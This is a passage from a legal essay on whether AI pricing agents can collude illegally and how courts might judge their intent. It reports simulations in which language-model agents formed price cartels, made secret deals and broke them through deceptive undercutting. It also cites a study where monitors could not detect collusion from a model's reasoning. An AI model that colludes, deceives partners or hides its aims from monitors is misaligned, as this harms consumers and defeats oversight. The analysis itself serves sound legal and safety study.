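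*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents can also make high prices harder to sustain, although a difference in model size alone had little effect. In the same study, telling the agents not to collude lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost. A similar instruction worked far less well on the small DeepSeek model tested in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). With the instruction, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, while the profit index fell from 44% to 19%. Similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4.

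### Models that could email each other

In the pricing experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives agents more freedom in a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices to finish with as much money as possible. In the competitive version, several models run machines in the same place.

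In a test reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that the later Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. That improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5, which was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

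In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email one another under pseudonyms (*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, Vending Times, 2026). Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 made price agreements while secretly charging less, broke 11 agreements in all, and finished with the most money (*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026).

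If managers had sent those emails, the case would be easy, because an offer to keep prices above $2.15 and a reply accepting it are direct evidence of an agreement. Breaking the deal afterwards is no defence. In the simulation, however, software sent the emails, and at a real company the staff might not know about such a deal. A court would have to decide whether to treat a program's messages as its owner's promise.

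The simulation described in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) suggests that plaintiffs should ask for the messages that pricing agents exchange with other companies, as well as the agents' prices. The article cautions that the simulation doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a sentence about keeping prices up can look like written evidence of intent. Fish and colleagues split their agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the first prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

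A model's explanation may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' plans affected their prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were about four cents higher than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about four cents. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which may have contributed to the change, but the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. An expert in a lawsuit could run the same test on a company's pricing agent, but not on a human manager.

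The plans are much weaker evidence of innocence. Fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned a price war, even though the agents kept prices high throughout. Someone reading a few pages of their notes would probably have found nothing suspicious.

Lee and Park compared models' written reasoning with their actual pricing and found that the two did not always match. When the Claude models wrote about cooperating, they generally priced that way, so a reader could have spotted the intention. But in one run with three firms, Sonnet 4.5 wrote about responding to both rivals, while the price data showed only one clear link between any of the firms. GPT-5's account of which firms it was watching fitted the data much better, yet it also kept prices above the competitive level, so an accurate explanation is not evidence of competitive behaviour. The method is fairly crude because it counts any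 price above the rival's last one as cooperative, whatever the reason.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it shows that a model's reasoning can look the same whether or not the model is keeping prices high. It reports that adjusting a model internally moved prices from almost competitive to highly collusive, but other models that read the model's reasoning detected no reliable difference. The adjustment was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary model's reasoning is misleading.

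A court should probably treat such text in a pricing model's logs as a lead to check by experiment, and even then it would be evidence only about the software. It becomes much stronger evidence against a company once someone there has read it. A manager who sees "My pricing coordination worked!" in a log and leaves the program running can no longer claim ignorance. The manager's later messages to colleagues may be more important evidence than the model's text.

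### The instruction to maximise profit

The prompt is the influence on a language model's behaviour that people most clearly choose. But an instruction to maximise profit is weak evidence of intent to collude, like any other profit target. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, profits depended heavily on a sentence or two in the prompt that few shop owners would question. An owner who didn't know that this wording affected profits can't have intended the effect. Even a cautious owner who asked the model whether it would collude might get no warning, since ChatGPT answered that it would not when Fish and colleagues asked it in 2024.

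The prompt would be better evidence of purpose if the firm had compared several. Suppose a retailer tries both prompts for a month each, notices that rivals match its price rises under the first, and keeps the first for that reason. Its choice shows what its staff wanted, much as Amazon's alleged experiments do in the Nessie case. If the retailer keeps whichever prompt earned more without asking why, its choice shows little more than a wish for profit.

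An instruction not to collude is just as ambiguous, since it lowered prices in one experiment and raised them in another. A firm that checked whether the instruction worked has a better claim to good faith than one that added it to a prompt and never checked. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust enforcement official at the Justice Department, took a similar view in May 2026 remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues. He said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company needs someone who understands how its pricing technology works.

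As these experiments become better known, a firm will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen its pricing program learning to keep prices high. That could be enough for liability under a law that punishes recklessness, but section 1 of the Sherman Act would still require an agreement.

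## Proposals for judging the purpose of AI that pursues goals

A kettle company tells an AI agent to raise its profit and lets it set the price. Each kettle costs the company $24, and its only rival charges $40. The agent tries several prices and finds that the rival matches every cut, so it settles on $40. Nobody told the agent to match the rival, and neither the agent nor the company's staff communicated with the rival. The invented figures below are daily averages over a long period.

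| Agent's price | Rival's price | Kettles sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | 50 | $800 |
| $36 | $36, because the rival matches | 55 | $660 |
| $36 | $40, if the rival did not react | 80 | $960 |

Probably nobody is liable under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the companies made no agreement. The *Quoine* rule, under which courts look to the programmer's knowledge, doesn't help much either, since no programmer chose the price. Some scholars would treat the agent's conduct as the company's. Others would not require proof of intent, or would place duties on the agent itself.

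### Treating the agent's conduct as the company's

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that tests of intent fail when nobody can tell how a program reached a decision. A court can't learn an opaque program's reasons from memos or cross-examination. The owner's intent is also hard to establish, because the owner may have been unable to predict what the program would do.

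Bathaee would largely keep the existing tests where AI only assists a human decision-maker. Where the AI acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits people placed on it and how carefully they monitored it. If a manager approves every kettle price, a court would examine the manager's intent in the usual way. If the company gave an opaque agent full control, set no price ceiling and never looked at the results, it would be much closer to liability under a law that requires intent, though it would still not have agreed on anything with its rival.

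This sliding scale partly replaces intent with carelessness, since a company can fail to check its agent without having decided to keep prices high. Bathaee would presumably answer that, without the scale, a company could escape any law that requires intent by choosing software it doesn't understand.

He rejects strict liability because people cannot take precautions against behaviour they cannot foresee. That argument seems too strong here, because even if the company cannot predict each price, it can test the agent, cap its prices or decide not to use it.

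The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis warned on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that if the law keeps equating corporate misconduct with employee misconduct, companies will escape most liability as algorithms take over decisions such as pricing. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he borrows a thesis from philosophy that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking, even a calculator. A company's mind would then include its algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he proposes that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it.

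The kettle company controls its agent and keeps the profit, so the agent's pricing would count as the company's. But the company would then only be treated as if a human manager had watched the rival and matched its price, which is legal. Attribution would matter far more if the agent had agreed by email with the rival's agent to stay at $40, as agents did in the vending-machine simulation, because the company could not defend itself by saying that no employee had made the deal.

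A court can attribute an agent's state of mind to a company only if the agent has something like one. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) therefore proposes formal measures of what a company knows through its AI systems. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) develop factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They think this would achieve what advocates of legal personhood for AI want without making the AI a legal person.

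Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" because these words can mislead people about whether existing injury law is adequate. She argues that the real difficulty is tracing harm back to the many people whose decisions contributed to it. This is a useful warning, but if we traced the kettle price back to the vendor, the engineer and the manager, we might find that none of them had thought about the rival.

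California has adopted a small part of the attribution approach. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including any intent the law requires.

### Requiring reasonable care instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways to apply the law to AI without looking for a state of mind in the program. First, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a law requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use AI should have to take reasonable care. Where the law demands more than reasonable care, as it does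 of a financial adviser who owes clients the highest care, a company should owe the same when it uses AI, so that it can't lower its duties by replacing people with software.

Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation and copyright, not to price-fixing. Under a hypothetical statute that made it an offence to raise prices across a market on purpose, the kettle company would probably be liable if it had switched on the agent without testing how it responded to rivals. This would still not prove a Section 1 violation, because presuming that the agent intended high prices does not establish that the rival agreed to anything.

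A court that applied only a standard of reasonable care would miss the moral difference between an accident and a plan. Suppose two kettle companies use the same agent. Managers at one chose it because a trial showed that it kept the rival's price up, while managers at the other never ran a trial. Both failed to take reasonable care, so the court would treat them alike, although only the first set out to make customers pay more.

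Ayres and Balkin answer that the law examines people's actual thoughts mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some understanding that his messages were threatening, because a lower standard might make people afraid to say lawful things. Ayres and Balkin are right that a program has no such freedom to protect, but its users do. A shop might give up useful pricing software because it can't tell what a court will consider reasonable.

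The law can also preserve the moral difference by judging people by their own intentions, as Ayres and Balkin would. Someone who writes a prompt to obtain defamatory material about a public figure would then be acting with malice. Courts could treat the managers who ran the trial similarly. A legislature could apply a standard of reasonable care when victims seek compensation and still require intent for prison sentences. The objection is therefore much stronger against criminal punishment than against making companies pay for the harm they cause.

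The approach works less well for offences defined mostly by intent. A trading firm can't take reasonable care to avoid spoofing unless the law defines spoofing by its effects, as European law partly does.

Some lawmakers and judges have moved in this direction. Ayres and Balkin cite a December 2023 Senate bill that would remove the state-of-mind requirement for securities violations involving AI and make a company liable unless it took reasonable steps to prevent them. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* describes a Canadian tribunal's decision that an airline was liable for information its chatbot had made up. Customers could reasonably believe the chatbot, so the tribunal did not need to ask what the chatbot or the airline had intended.

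### Defining intent in the program

A court could instead look for intent in the agent, if it had a definition that did not depend on a human mind. Ashton derives several such definitions from criminal law. Under one, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims to bring it about. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. The agent also intends any intermediate step that its aim requires.

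Under Ashton's definition of oblique intent, an agent also intends a side effect if it is almost certain to follow from the action, or to follow if the plan succeeds. A man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths even if his bomb will probably fail. Likewise, the kettle agent may doubt that the rival will stay at $40, but customers will certainly have less money left for groceries if the plan works, and the agent obliquely intends that outcome if it can foresee it.

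An agent has ulterior intent if it is already committed to doing something in certain future circumstances and would then intend the result. The kettle agent, for example, might be committed to starting a price war if the rival ever charges less than $40. Ashton worries that if this definition applied to crimes of attempt, an AI could be committing a crime from the moment somebody switched it on, even if the circumstances never arose.

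One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad because it leaves almost no difference between a goal and a side effect. Even if an agent had no explicit aim of causing a result, he would infer that aim if the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. A price of $36 would have left customers with more money for groceries, so the agent could count as aiming to deprive them of that money.

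#### A causal test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, draw that line with a comparison. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so their growth is part of her reason. More formally, let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let U be what it tries to maximise. The agent intentionally causes an outcome O in circumstances e if there are:

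- an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed
- a set of outcomes Y that includes O
- for each outcome in Y, a set of circumstances in which it is guaranteed, with e among the circumstances for O

such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y guaranteed]

Here E is the expected value, and "guaranteed" means that each outcome stays as it would have been under π. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the inequality. This requirement excludes irrelevant side effects.

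In the kettle example, π is charging $40, π̂ is charging $36, and O is the rival staying at $40. The left side is $800. If the rival's price is guaranteed, the right side is $960 and the inequality holds. Without the guarantee, the right side is $660 and the inequality fails. The agent therefore intentionally kept the rival's price at $40.

A price cut would be no more profitable if customers were guaranteed to have less money for groceries. The right side would still be $660, so the agent did not intend that harm. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so a court that wanted to include foreseen harm would also need something like Ashton's oblique intent.

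If customers are instead loyal and the rival never reacts to the agent's price, a cut to $36 raises sales only to 60 kettles, for a profit of $720. The agent again charges $40, but not in order to influence the rival, since $40 would earn more ($800) even if the rival's price were guaranteed. The definition therefore distinguishes this agent from the earlier one, although both charge the same price.

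#### What the test needs

To apply the definition directly, an expert would have to know the agent's goal and its model of the market. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that requires neither. The expert runs the agent, guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. To test the kettle agent, the expert would need a working copy and a simulated market in which to lock the rival's price at $40. If the agent then drops its own price to $36, it had been charging $40 partly to keep the rival at $40. Plaintiffs would normally need discovery to get the copy.

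Ward and colleagues illustrate the method with a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although its designers had wanted it to collect coins. A program trained with coins in varied places did change course.

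The behavioural version assumes that the agent adapts well to new situations. A simple learning program that has stopped learning may repeat its old price when the rival's price is locked, so the expert would have to let it learn again. Changing the situation can also change how a model understands it. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the added claim may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or weigh the harm more heavily, so a naive reading of the test could wrongly suggest that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

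Even a perfect test would show only what the agent was aiming at. Ashton accepts that the software's intent does not prove its owner's, but thinks it could be evidence of the owner's state of mind. This approach alone would not make anyone at the kettle company liable. But if the staff had run the test before using the agent and seen the result, they could hardly deny knowing why it charged $40.

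### Banning properties and auditing results

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival for cutting its price. A plaintiff would then not have to prove an agreement. The kettle company would be liable if its agent responded to a rival's price cut with an even lower price to push the rival back to $40. Matching the cut would have to remain legal, because firms also match price cuts when they compete.

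*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) points out problems with the two ways of enforcing such a ban that Harrington discussed. Inspecting source code is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Testing a program on simulated markets covers only a tiny share of the situations it will face, and the program might behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's software did in the emissions scandal.

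They would audit a seller's actual prices and sales instead. An auditor calculates how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with some other price, while its rivals' prices stayed as they were at that moment. This is the seller's calibrated regret:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [profit at σ(p) − profit at p]

T is the number of pricing rounds, p is the price in each round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged $40, charge $36". A competitive seller's regret should approach zero as it learns. The kettle agent fails this test because charging $36 while the rival stayed at $40 would have earned $960 − $800 = $160 more a day. Ward and colleagues use the same comparison to identify intent, but the auditor can apply it without deciding what the agent intended.

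In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, prices range from 0 to 1, and one seller always charges 0.66. The other charges 0.30 to buyers it knows will pay little and 0.66 to everyone else. A weaker audit that only checks whether a single fixed price would have earned the second seller more would pass it, because no such price exists. But the seller could have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, which the stronger audit detects. Under the stronger audit, sellers may still respond to shared information, as hotels do when they all raise prices on busy weekdays.

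#### Data and costs

If the agent has always charged $40, nobody knows how many kettles it would have sold at $36. The original audit therefore requires a program to give every price some chance of being chosen in each round, and to record those chances. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the available data, so a seller that never tries lower prices would find it hard to pass.

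The auditor may also know only a range for the seller's costs. A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. At a cost of *c*, the kettle company has no reason to undercut its rival if 80(36 − *c*) is no more than 50(40 − *c*), which is true when *c* is at least about $29.33. An auditor who accepted costs of up to $30 would pass the agent, even though each kettle costs $24. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that programs using Q-learning could pass this way while charging more than the competitive price. They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are realistic for the market.

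#### Is it fair to fail the kettle agent?

The agent correctly predicted that its rival would match a price cut and that its own profit would then fall to $660, yet it fails the audit for not cutting its price. Courts have avoided condemning people for such decisions. In 1988 Judge Breyer asked how one could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

Hartline, Long and Zhang reply that such an order is practicable for software, because programmers already know how to write algorithms that achieve low regret whatever their rivals do. They regard algorithms that anticipate rivals' reactions as part of the problem. Their reply shows that companies could comply, but not whether lawmakers should prohibit software from doing what a shop owner may do. The argument for treating software differently is that it can watch a rival constantly and respond at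 once, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

Under this proposal, the kettle company would be liable whether or not anyone intended the price, and the rival would face its own audit. The recent laws on rent software in New York and New Jersey come closest to a ban on properties of pricing programs. But they restrict the data a program collects and how it uses them, and neither law would cover an agent that learned from its own sales to match a rival's price.

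### Giving the agent legal duties

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would place duties directly on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights. They call an entity a "legal actor" if it has duties and the law recognises it as acting for itself. They write that people don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They argue that AI agents should be designed to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

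Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to assess an AI agent's. A court could treat the agent as knowing any information its user gave it, and could infer its intent from its instructions and training. The court could also consider the agent's written reasoning and scientific studies of its inner workings. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating a lack of incriminating reasoning as proof of innocence, because it is unclear how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its decision.

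Lawmakers could also create separate AI offences that require no mental element. An agent would commit such an offence if it did the forbidden act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

The kettle agent could keep charging $40 under most versions of this proposal, because a human manager could lawfully do so. It would have to refuse if the rival's agent suggested that neither charge less than $40. Less explicit messages would be harder to handle, because the agent would have to judge what counts as an agreement. The judges in the guitar case disagreed on that question. If the agent did join a price-fixing deal, people would still be responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

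But a duty placed on the agent itself would be hard to enforce, because the agent has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that enforcement is the real problem, and that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it. Companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may act without an identifiable person in that role.

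O'Keefe and colleagues rely on design more than on punishment. Before a company uses an agent, a regulator could require it to show that the agent refuses illegal instructions. This approach doesn't depend on the agent fearing a penalty. They acknowledge that it may be hard to make advanced AI obey the law reliably, so somebody must still be responsible for its failures.

Lawmakers have considered rules of this kind. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider, including "lawlessness", meaning disregard for duties that a person in the same situation would have. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would be a crime, an intentional wrong or negligence by an adult of sound mind. Merely matching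 a rival's price is none of these, so the developer of the kettle agent would owe the customers nothing under the bill.
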